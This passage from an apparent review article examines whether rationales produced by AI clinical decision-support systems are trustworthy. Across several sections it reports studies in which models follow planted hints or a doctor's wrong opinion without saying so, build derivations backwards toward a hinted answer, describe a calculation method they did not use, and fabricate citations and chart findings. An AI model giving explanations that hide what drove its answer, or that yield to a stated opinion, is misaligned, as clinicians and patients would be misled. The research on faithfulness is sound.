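They also tried a version of Turpin's position trick, but it had little effect. After three examples with the correct answer at B, the models chose a wrong B only 1% or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but that omission would count against an explanation only if the pattern had influenced the answer, and here it almost never did.

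### Seven kinds of hint

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, ran a much larger test with 1,804 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 500 came from a public set. A language model wrote the other 1,304 from Chinese textbooks and licensing examinations, and medical annotators checked them. The researchers posed each question once without a hint and 14 times with one, using seven kinds of hint and pointing each kind at two different options. Some hints appealed to a clinical guideline, to the user's opinion or to a dubious source. Others highlighted an option, implied the answer through structured data, built a preference into the scoring instructions, or referred to the model's earlier answer. Seven models produced about 189,000 responses, and another language model judged whether each one acknowledged the hint.

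Acknowledgement rates varied widely. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model trained to reason at length, had rates of up to 84%, while GPT-4o's were 20% to 30%. The researchers left OpenAI's o4-mini out of this comparison because it often declined to show its reasoning. Models acknowledged hints framed as guidelines most often, perhaps because guidelines are a respected source. Average acknowledgement was below 10% for structured data and for references to an earlier answer.

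The low score for earlier answers may be partly an artefact. Ji and colleagues report that this hint rarely changed the final answer, and they ran the models with some randomness, so some of the few changes may have happened by chance. In those cases, an explanation that did not mention the hint would have been correct.

The printed formula also doesn't seem to match the reported scores. It divides the acknowledged changes by all the hinted prompts, so the score could never exceed the share of answers that changed. The paper reports that QwQ-32B scored 84% and resisted hints better than average, which could not both be true under that definition. The scores make more sense as a share of the changed answers, as in the formula above.

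On the public questions, resistance to hints correlated with acknowledging them at −0.72 across models, so models that followed hints less often also tended to acknowledge them less. Ji and colleagues interpret this figure the opposite way. The correlation was close to zero on the new questions, and only six models had acknowledgement scores, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. The result still deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because it is a reason not to assume that a more robust model will be more likely to acknowledge the hints it follows.

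### When the hint is a doctor's opinion

Doctors routinely write their opinions in hospital charts, and these opinions can act as hints even though nobody writes "the correct answer is B" there. The ward-round line "Plan: hold lisinopril" in the invented case is one such hint.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's opinion affects models' recommendations, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models at various reasoning settings, for a total of 21 variants, and ran each case 20 times. A model first received the case alone and listed possible diagnoses and next steps. It then received the case with an expert's lists, which included the correct diagnosis, and an instruction to do its own analysis. In a third condition, the lists came from an imaginary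 inexperienced doctor who had missed the diagnosis and proposed some harmful steps.

The models' lists became more like the doctor's. The share of runs that had at least three next steps in common with the expert rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The expert's input made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to list the correct diagnosis, although some of that gain must come from copying, since the diagnosis was on the expert's list. The inexperienced doctor's input made them an average of 5.4 points less likely to list it, with a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost none for Gemini 3 Pro.

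Harmful suggestions spread in the same way. Of the harmful steps that clinicians rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one run, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting 11.1%. Keeping only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs cut the average across all variants from 32.1% to 5.3%, while retaining about 73% of the helpful steps.

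Lopez and colleagues mainly measured how much the output overlapped with the doctor's lists, not whether it credited the doctor. Their results therefore show that opinions steer recommendations, but not how often the output acknowledges this influence. The researchers worry that the borrowed content appears as the model's own analysis, which makes it hard for the doctor to recognise.

In a further experiment, a model chose a diagnosis and a simulated doctor then argued for a different one. GPT-4o switched every time when it was wrong and the doctor argued for the right diagnosis, and 97.0% of the time when it was right and the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one. It was therefore only about 1.03 times as likely to agree when the doctor was right, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the doctor was right. For the versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering, the figures were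 about 27% and 6%, a ratio of roughly four. Their agreement is stronger evidence, but they also rejected most of the correct arguments. The ratios are rough because the two figures come from different sets of cases.

When the doctor's input began with a statement of uncertainty, GPT-5 without extended reasoning recovered the accuracy it had lost because of the inexperienced doctor's input, and it kept the benefit of the expert's input. However, this warning did not reliably stop it from repeating the most dangerous steps.

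### Race, sex and living conditions

Unlike a doctor's opinion, a patient's race is usually irrelevant to the decision, and a rationale that cites only clinical findings could hide its influence.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 licensing-style questions. They made six versions of each question, each opening with a sentence that gave the patient a different combination of race and sex, and compared the answers with those to the original. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

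The same six models also changed an average of 22.5% of their answers when Bolla and colleagues merely reworded the questions, so adding race and sex disturbed the answers about as much as a neutral edit. Some of the added sentences also contradicted the case. If a question did not open with the patient's age, the software gave the age as 45, even when the patient was a newborn. The study shows that the answers were unstable, but not that race or sex had a particular effect on them.

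Bias can also appear openly in the text. Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, gave GPT-4o 84 pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis. Three palliative care doctors rated the pairs, and 26% of their ratings indicated bias. In one pair, a dying patient in great pain was either white or Hispanic. GPT-4o recommended opioids for both, but discussed cultural factors and fears of addiction only for the Hispanic patient. This bias is visible mainly to someone who has both answers, and a doctor who received only the one about the Hispanic patient might take it for thoughtful advice.

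*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how strongly each fact in a question affects a model's answer with how often the model's explanations mention that fact. In one medical question, the patient's living conditions and medical history had the largest effects on Claude's answer, at least 0.38 each on the study's scale. Claude's explanations frequently omitted both but always mentioned the physical examination, whose effect was 0.05. On the same question, the examination had the largest effect on GPT-3.5's answer, but most of its explanations left it out.

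A reviewer should worry about this pattern, in which a respectable clinical finding appears in the rationale but a social fact has more influence on the answer. But the evidence comes from a single question and old models. None of these studies shows how often a patient's race or sex changes a real recommendation without appearing in the reasons.

### Looking inside the model

All the experiments so far compare inputs with outputs. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look for an influence directly, even if the text never mentions it.

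At each step, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, x. Single numbers in the list seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers often train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum of learned features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of one feature in this text. Training forces most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. The researchers then guess a feature's meaning from the texts that activate it most strongly. To test whether the feature affects the output, they add a multiple of its direction to x and let the model continue, a method called steering.

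Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features associated with Black patients in Google's Gemma-2 models. The features they found responded to "African American" but also to "incarceration". Strengthening such a feature made the models write about Black patients and could bring harmful associations into the text. Ahsan and Wallace report mixed results on reducing bias, but they consider SAEs more promising than chain of thought for detecting reliance on race, and advise against trusting chain of thought for that purpose.

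Another technique records part of the model's internal state as it reads a text about one kind of patient, then copies that into the model as it processes a case. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) used this to change the patient's sex or race without editing the case. The model produced 500 lists of possible diagnoses for each version. The correct diagnosis's average position in the list differed by 0.24 places between male and female patients and by 0.08 places between Black and white patients. Both differences were statistically significant but tiny, and each comes from a single case.

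A search for features can also miss an influence. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of credit decisions, found that steering a model along a direction associated with race changed its decisions, but sparse autoencoders applied to four of the model's layers found no feature for race. The information may have been spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it. A hospital that finds no "race feature" in its system therefore cannot conclude that race has no effect.

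### Tracing a diagnosis

Anthropic's attribution graphs also trace how features affect one another. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from features much like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they recorded which features were active and calculated how much each one contributed to later features and to the next word, which gave them a graph from prompt to output. They removed the weak links and grouped and labelled the remaining features by hand. They then suppressed some of these features in the original model to check whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

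In their medical case, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has pain under her right ribs, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. Asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, the model answered visual disturbances. The graph showed that the findings activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that isn't named in the prompt. Those features promoted the answer, since disturbed vision is a warning sign of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. A rationale that cited suspected pre-eclampsia would therefore have named a real cause of the answer.

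In other cases, the model's explanation was a less accurate account of its computation. Barez and colleagues describe one in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that reached 4, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to the hinted answer. In another case, the model added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

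The ward-round plan is an obvious clinical counterpart to the trigonometry case, but no attribution graph has shown a clinical system working backwards like this.

The graphs cover only part of the computation. The substitute does not reproduce the model exactly, and the graph lumps whatever it misses into error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. These patterns determine what information moves from one word to another, so the method cannot explain why the model attended to one line of a chart and not the next. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, most of which were far shorter than a patient's chart. A hospital that uses a commercial model also has no access to the internal numbers the method needs.

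### Does silence make an explanation unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues think it is a serious failure when reasoning text omits a hint that changed the model's answer. They expect the text to include the causes that mattered, such as this hint, but not every internal operation. Someone who relies on an explanation that omits the hint will predict the wrong answer for the next case, in which the hint is absent. They also suspect that the problem arises partly because a model carries out many calculations in parallel, while a written explanation is a single sequence that can follow only one or a few of them.

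Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept that the text leaves things out but dispute the conclusion, because every explanation has to be selective. If a recommendation depended on both the ward-round plan and the potassium, a rationale that mentions only the potassium is incomplete but true. A test that checks only for mention of the plan would fail this rationale, yet pass one that mentioned the plan and got everything else wrong. Developers could also train a model to mention planted hints without making its other stated reasons more accurate.

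In experiments with three small models answering general-knowledge questions, at least 80% of the explanations failed the usual hint test. The researchers then replaced the failed explanations with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so some of the failed explanations had been contributing to the answer.

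They also measured how the hint's influence reached the answer. Let x be the question, c the reasoning that the model writes for it, x_h the question with the hint, and c_h the reasoning written after the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c),

averaged over the questions. Suppose that a model gives "withhold lisinopril" a probability of 0.30 when neither the chart nor the reasoning reflects the ward-round plan. Adding the plan to the chart but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability to 0.50, for a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving the plan out but inserting the reasoning that the model wrote after reading it raises the probability to 0.65, for an indirect effect of 0.35. In Zaman and Srivastava's main experiment, where the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably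 different from zero for every model and set of questions. Linzmayer and Elhadad's truncated reasoning suggests that the same thing happens with medical questions.

This is good evidence that the text affected the answer, but weaker evidence that it was faithful, because reasoning can carry a hint's influence to the answer while giving the reader a false idea of where the answer came from. In the example, the model's paragraph about potassium raises the probability of "withhold", but the model wrote that paragraph because of the plan.

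Their argument from repeated sampling has a similar weakness. They had each model answer the same question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B with 16 explanations, which they take as a sign that the model could report the hint but often lacked the room. But a doctor normally receives one explanation. If every explanation had the same independent chance q of mentioning the hint, then 1 − (1 − q)¹⁶ = 0.9, and q would be only about 13%. For hints hidden in structured data or in visual marks, extra samples from the three small models hardly helped.

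Zaman and Srivastava claim only that leaving an influence out of the stated reasons does not prove those reasons unfaithful, and they are right. But Barez and colleagues have the stronger argument about oversight. A doctor who wants to know when the system will fail needs to know what causes its output to change, which a true but minor reason does not show.

### The rate depends on who counts

Both sides rely on someone deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint, which is hard. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as the judge and checked it against their own labels. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Their results still held when they kept only explanations that contained none of the hint's words.

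Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which 12 open-weight models had followed a hint on general or scientific questions. The first searched for phrases listed in a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), such as "professor suggests" and "according to the expert". The second passed the texts without a matching phrase to a panel of three language models. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

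| Cases | Phrase search | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hints | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Hints that appeal to the user's or an expert's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Hints about how a grader will score the answer | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |

The methods disagree most about hints that state someone's opinion, which are also the hints most likely to occur in a clinic. A model may write "the professor suggests B, but let me check" and then argue for B on other grounds. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, while a stricter judge may decide that the text presents the professor's view as irrelevant. The choice of method also affects how models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by the third.

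Published acknowledgement rates for DeepSeek-R1 vary widely. Chen, Benton and colleagues reported 39%, Chua and Evans reported 59%, and Young reported 74.8% or 94.8%, depending on the judge. The studies also used different prompts and versions of the model, so the choice of judge does not explain the whole range.

Young examined the models' full reasoning, whereas Afolabi and colleagues examined the short explanations that commercial models return with their answers. A rationale field is much more like those short explanations, so Young's high rates are not grounds for reassurance about rationale fields. A model could discuss the ward-round plan at length in its reasoning and leave it out of the two sentences that reach the doctor.

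### What this means for someone reading the rationale

A doctor can still judge the stated reason on its merits, but should be much more careful about treating the recommendation as a second opinion. Suppose a doctor writes "hold lisinopril" in the chart in the morning, and that afternoon the system recommends withholding it and explains why in terms of potassium excretion. The system may be repeating the doctor's view, but the doctor can't tell this from the rationale, which contains only physiology. Lopez and colleagues suggest that doctors who use a highly compliant model get its independent assessment before entering their own. This is difficult when the system reads the whole chart, which already contains colleagues' opinions. The developer could run the system again without the assessment and plan sections, then show the doctor whether the recommendation changed.

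A single record is of little use for detecting whether a patient's race or sex influenced a recommendation. One would expect a rationale that cites only potassium whether or not the system used the patient's race. To find out, the hospital would have to run a perturbation test on many charts, changing only the patient's race.

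## Checking the observation, evidence and expected outcome fields

A hospital that cannot edit a model's reasoning can still check the observation field against the chart, the evidence base field against the cited document, and the expected outcome field against the patient's later results.

### Observations and the chart

Some of the most direct evidence comes from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians could press a button to send visit notes to GPT-4o and get comments on diagnosis, tests and treatment. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these responses and found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of them (3.4%).

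Their comments gave a cause for 30 of the 50. In 14 responses, the model misidentified a drug or an abbreviation. For example, it expanded "FGC" (fair general condition) to "female genital circumcision". Eight responses contradicted the notes, including one that stated a patient had no signs of dehydration when the notes contained nothing about hydration. The other eight misinterpreted a measurement, for example by treating an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although it is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A doctor who checked the chart would catch the claim about dehydration, but the chart would not reveal the error about saturation because the model reported the figure correctly.

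Most other studies check notes and summaries, in which the model restates the record without recommending anything. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, reported in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and judged 44% of the invented ones serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. Stanford University (2026) describes physicians' feedback on 100 discharge summaries from MedAgentBrief. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software flagged ten possible omissions in each of 25 model-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians judged which omissions mattered. The physicians who reviewed 20 explanations for Lu and colleagues also recorded errors.

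| Material | Unit counted | Invented or wrong | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in Kenya (Agweyu and colleagues) | Response | 3.4% | |
| Clinical notes (Asgari and colleagues) | Sentence | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Discharge summaries (Stanford University) | Summary | 2% invented, 20% inaccurate | 25% |
| Summaries of hospital stays (*OmitEHR*) | Summary | | 96% |
| Explanations of breathing support (Lu and colleagues) | Explanation | 15% | 30% |

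Much of the spread comes from whether the rate is measured per sentence or per note. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of being invented, a 20-sentence note would have a probability of 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%, of containing at least one invented sentence. An observation field usually holds one sentence, so the per-sentence rate is the better guide to how often the field is invented.

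The rates also depend on how thoroughly reviewers check. In the *OmitEHR* study, two clinicians considered ten candidate omissions for each summary, and both confirmed at least one in 24 of the 25 summaries. Clinicians also disagree about what counts as an error. In *CARE* (2026), pairs of clinicians marked invented sentences in the same documents, and their agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

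A check against the chart also assumes that the chart is right, which is less safe now that language models write parts of it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports on an audit of three commercial systems that draft notes from recorded consultations. Two of them recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. If a recommendation system then cited a finding from one of those examinations in its observation field, a doctor who checked the chart would find it there.

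### True observations that mislead

Omissions were more common than inventions in every study in the table that counted both. Fox and colleagues cite three other audits of model-written notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors.

An omission from the observation field matters when the missing finding would change the action. Suppose the woman's medication list shows that another doctor started her on potassium tablets two days ago. The entry "Potassium rose from 4.8 to 5.9 mmol/L in three days" is still correct, and a doctor who looks up both values will confirm it. But the tablets are a likely cause of the rise, and a doctor who stops the lisinopril and leaves her on the tablets may have stopped the wrong drug.

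One of the Stanford summaries had a similar fault. It correctly noted that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but this wording suggests that the same treatment was continuing. It left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and was taking the oral drugs to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A physician rated the summary as likely to cause moderate harm, although independent reviewers judged that it posed no risk.

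Omissions take longer to find than false statements. A doctor can check a potassium level by opening one result, but has to read the rest of the chart to find out what the field leaves out, which is the work the system was supposed to save.

Automated checkers are also poor at detecting missing facts. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each a complete note and a copy with one error, and had language models score both. Across eight versions of the checker, the flawed note got the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where chance is 50%. Rewording the instructions barely helped. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with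 omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

Listing the facts first might work better for an observation field, because few facts bear on a single recommendation. For lisinopril, a pharmacist could list kidney function, other drugs that raise potassium, the condition of the blood sample and the reason for the prescription. Software could then display all four, whether or not the model cites them.

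Doctors also leave things out of their notes. Fox and colleagues compared 53 clinician-written notes from a public collection with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7. Their standard was stricter than ordinary documentation requires, but the result is a reason not to assume that models omit more than doctors do.

### Three ways a citation can fail

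*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. Each question checks for a different error, and the lisinopril record could contain any of them.

| Error | In the lisinopril record | How a reviewer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| False source | The hospital has no guideline on high potassium. | Search for the document |
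| Real source that does not support the claim | The guideline advises withholding ACE inhibitors above 6.0 mmol/L, not 5.5. | Read the passage |
| Real source that does not apply | The 5.5 threshold is only for patients with acute kidney injury, which this woman does not have. | Compare the patient with those the guideline covers |

False sources are the easiest errors to count. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages, asked models to supply it, and searched four indexes for every title they received. The title matched no paper in 55.4% of 24,518 responses, and in 35.3% of responses from the five models released in 2026. Some responses combined a real title with the wrong identifier, such as the title of a study of fat tissue with the PubMed number of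 an orthodontics paper.

A model's fabrication rate can be low partly because the model refuses requests. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10.2% of all requests, but it declined 52.1% of them, and 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. A refusal is better than an invented guideline, but a form that requires a source in every record discourages refusals unless it also allows an entry such as "no source found".

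These rates probably overstate the problem for a well-built hospital system. The models had no web search, and 50 of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference, so a suitable real source may have been hard to find. Famous evidence is easier to cite. Qi and Pan (2026), in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, asked three older models for the key trials of immune drugs in advanced lung cancer and could trace all 46 sources the models gave. But none of the models gave a specific guideline reference, which is often what an evidence base field needs. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, an audit in neurocritical care, also found that rates differed between topics, though it covered only ten.

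Web search can supply real documents, but they may not support the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* using SourceCheckup, which checks the statements in a model's answer against the sources it cites. They applied it to seven models, 800 medical questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support from their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. The 30% figure is more relevant to an evidence base field, which normally backs a single claim. Newer models may do better. Software such as EviGen can check whether a quotation appears in its source, but an accurate quotation can still fail to support the claim.

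### Whether the source fits the patient

*Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HCC-STAR, a model that uses the records of people with liver cancer to rank treatments, with supporting evidence for each. Three senior specialists scored that evidence in 60 cases for completeness (whether it covered the required guideline sections and levels of evidence), correctness (whether the cited source agreed with the claim) and consistency (whether it suited the patient). HCC-STAR scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on all three.

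Hospitals could use the same scoring to audit an evidence base field, because it separates inaccurate citations from inapplicable ones. HCC-STAR's win is less informative, because the team had trained it on liver cancer cases and guidelines, while the other two were general models that are now old.

A source can also fit the patient and still be weak evidence. *Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) presents SCEPTER, a system that generates several competing hypotheses from a case description and searches the medical literature for each. It extracts claims from the papers, gives more weight to those from stronger study designs, and reports contradictory findings. Across 150 cases, it reduced an average of 576 papers to seven claims and three recommendations. Because it searches the literature for each competing hypothesis before recommending anything, it is less likely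 to find support only for a decision already made.

But a study's design does not show whether its patients resemble this one. A large randomised trial of lisinopril that excluded people with high potassium would rank as strong evidence but be of little use for this woman. The main results also measure how much SCEPTER condensed the literature and how varied the remaining evidence was, so they do not establish that its recommendations were right.

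*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) presents the most detailed test of whether models can connect evidence to a patient. It contains 1,536 questions written by physicians in China, who broke each expected answer into separate criteria and linked every medical claim to a passage in a particular version of a source. To check whether a cited guideline applied, the physicians compared the case with the guideline's population, test method, units, thresholds, country and version. A model's score is the share of available points it earns, with no points for any question on which it makes a safety-critical error.

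All ten models answered at least 311 of 319 questions about guideline content correctly. When they received real laboratory reports and had to recognise the clinical problem themselves, their scores fell to between 0.182 and 0.447. The average scores for the steps in those cases were:

| Step | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant clinical information | 0.770 |
| Calculating clinical indices | 0.392 |
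| Matching the findings to evidence | 0.165 |
| Applying the evidence | 0.366 |
| Recommending what to do next | 0.160 |

For disorders of water, electrolytes and acid–base balance, the category closest to the lisinopril case, the models' average score was only 0.140.

Every model scored higher for applying evidence than for matching it, which may be because of how matching was scored. To earn points for matching evidence, a response had to state the rule and name its source, but the prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model that applied the right rule without naming it lost those points. Most of the sources were also Chinese guidelines, and an answer based on an equivalent international guideline may have earned no credit. The scores therefore don't show that models find the right facts and then choose the wrong guideline. Models might do better with an evidence base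 field, which asks for the source directly. The physicians who checked the automated grading agreed with one another least about evidence application, so even experts find it hard to judge.

Following a guideline doesn't guarantee good advice either. The physicians in Lu and colleagues' study found 95% of the recommendations consistent with the guidelines but agreed with only 65% of them. In Kenya, reviewers judged that 99% of responses fully or mostly followed local guidelines, yet 115 responses contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Only 14 responses fell short of the guidelines, so at least 101 of the potentially harmful ones fully or mostly followed them.

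### Scoring the expected outcome as a forecast

The expected outcome in the invented record is a potassium below 5.5 mmol/L within 48 hours. This specifies a measurement, a threshold and a deadline, so any two people who read the later blood test should agree on whether the prediction came true. If the field contained only "Potassium should improve", someone could count almost any fall, at any time, as a success.

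One failed prediction is weak evidence against a system, since a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong. A hospital has to score many predictions together, and it learns more if each comes with a probability. One common measure is the Brier score:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of patients, pᵢ is the predicted probability of the outcome for patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 otherwise. A perfect score is 0.

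Suppose doctors withhold lisinopril from 100 patients on the system's advice, and potassium falls below 5.5 within 48 hours in 70 of them. If the system gave this outcome a probability of 90% every time, each of the 70 successes adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 30 failures adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The Brier score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81)/100 = 0.25. Other forecasts for the same patients would score as follows.

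| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% for every patient | 0.30 |
| 90% for every patient | 0.25 |
| 50% for every patient | 0.25 |
| 70% for every patient | 0.21 |
| 90% for 60 patients, of whom 54 succeed, and 40% for the other 40, of whom 16 succeed | 0.15 |

The invented record gives no probability, so the hospital would have to treat its prediction as a forecast of 100%, the worst forecast in the table. Forecasting 90% for everyone is so overconfident that it scores no better than forecasting 50% for everyone.

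A forecast is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as its probabilities imply. A forecast of 70% for all 100 patients is calibrated, but it does not help a doctor decide whose potassium to recheck sooner. The forecast that divides the patients into two groups is also calibrated, and it scores better because it separates those likely to respond from the rest. *Before the Clinic* (2025) explains that the Brier score combines calibration and separation. A hospital should therefore check calibration separately, for example by counting how many of the forecasts near 90% came true.

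The result also depends on which patients the hospital can include. The prediction applies only if the doctor follows the advice, so the hospital cannot count patients who stayed on lisinopril. It also cannot count those who had no blood test by the deadline. If doctors skip the test mainly in patients who seem well, the system may look worse than it is. Even an accurate prediction does not show that the advice was good, since potassium might have fallen just as often in patients who kept taking lisinopril.

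### How well models forecast in medicine

No published study appears to have scored the expected outcome field of a clinical recommendation directly. The closest is by Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*. They took the notes from 702 hospital admissions, divided each set at a random point before discharge, and had a language model write questions about what would happen next, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. The language model then found the answers in the later notes. The forecasting models received only the earlier ones. These are the results on 500 questions that the team had kept out of training:

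| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The same probability (24.8%) every time | 0.200 |
| gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model | 0.199 |
| GPT-5 | 0.146 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training on outcomes | 0.145 |

Without extra training, gpt-oss-120b did no better than a constant guess. GPT-5's score, where lower is better, was about 27% lower than the constant guess's, so a general model can make useful clinical forecasts from notes. But many of the questions were about what doctors would do, such as whether they would start a drug, so a model could do well partly by predicting doctors' habits. None of the forecasts depended on anyone following a recommendation.

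Other recent results suggest that hospitals should not rely on a model's stated probabilities without checking them. In *Cite What You Explore* (2026), which forecast eight diseases, the raw probabilities scored worse than always predicting each disease's actual rate. *TwinWeaver* (2026) describes a cancer model that ranked patients well in two clinical trials but whose probabilities still needed adjustment. On a related task, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 did worse than a constant 50% when they judged how likely scientific hypotheses were given the evidence.

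A model that chooses good actions may be poor at estimating probabilities. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), the model with the best Brier score ranked fourth of five at choosing the right action.

Developers can correct some of this by adjusting the probabilities to match outcomes in a separate group of patients, which improved the scores in *Cite What You Explore*. If a model's 90% predictions are right 70% of the time, the adjustment changes them to 70%. But it can't distinguish between two patients who received the same probability.

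Clinicians in one study also judged forward-looking text without waiting for outcomes. In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) combined a conventional model that predicts death within a year of a first heart failure diagnosis with four GPT-4.1 components that write text for clinicians. One clinician rated the text for ten synthetic patients on a scale of 1 to 5. Explanations of the risk prediction's certainty averaged 4.70 for reliability and 4.20 for accuracy. Guidance on reducing future risks averaged 2.60 and 1.70, and the clinician called it unrealistic and frequently ungrounded. Two other clinicians tried the system and generally liked it, but the team concluded that its speculative or forward-looking guidance was unsatisfactory.

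This is weak evidence about expected outcome fields. The clinician who gave the ratings had helped develop the method, and the guidance was mostly advice about care, with no later results to compare it with. The researchers did score the conventional model against real deaths, and its Brier score was 0.135, while forecasting the cohort's 22% death rate for every patient would score about 0.17. A developer could therefore take the probability for an expected outcome field from a similar conventional model and use the language model only to put it into words.

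### True claims and the cause of the recommendation

All three fields in the lisinopril record could pass these checks even if the model had copied the ward-round plan. A failed check is only slightly more informative about what caused the recommendation, since the model may have recommended "withhold" because it misread the potassium. If the cited guideline doesn't exist, its contents cannot have guided the recommendation, although the invented citation might have influenced it if the model wrote the citation first. A doctor who has time to make these checks can use them to reject a bad argument without knowing how the model reached its recommendation.

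## Experiments with clinicians who read the reasons

Checking a record's fields helps only if clinicians do it, and a persuasive reason may discourage them from checking. Several experiments have measured how clinicians' decisions change when advice comes with reasons. Ideally, the reasons would help clinicians who are wrong accept correct advice and those who are right reject wrong advice. A change in average accuracy doesn't show which of these happened.

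Two rates keep them apart:

Uptake = (switches to the system's correct answer) / (cases in which the clinician was wrong at first and the system was right)

Resistance = (correct answers kept) / (cases in which the clinician was right at first and the system was wrong)

Low resistance is a form of overreliance. Suppose doctors make 100 decisions. In 20 of them the doctor is wrong at first and the system is right, and in five the doctor is right at first and the system is wrong. Without reasons, uptake is 50% and resistance is 80%, so the advice corrects ten decisions and spoils one. Now suppose persuasive reasons raise uptake to 80% but cut resistance to 40%. The advice then corrects 16 decisions and spoils three. The net gain rises from nine to 13, even though the doctors are now three times as likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one.

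### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists the same 20 cases from a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words. They had 13.6 years of medical experience on average.

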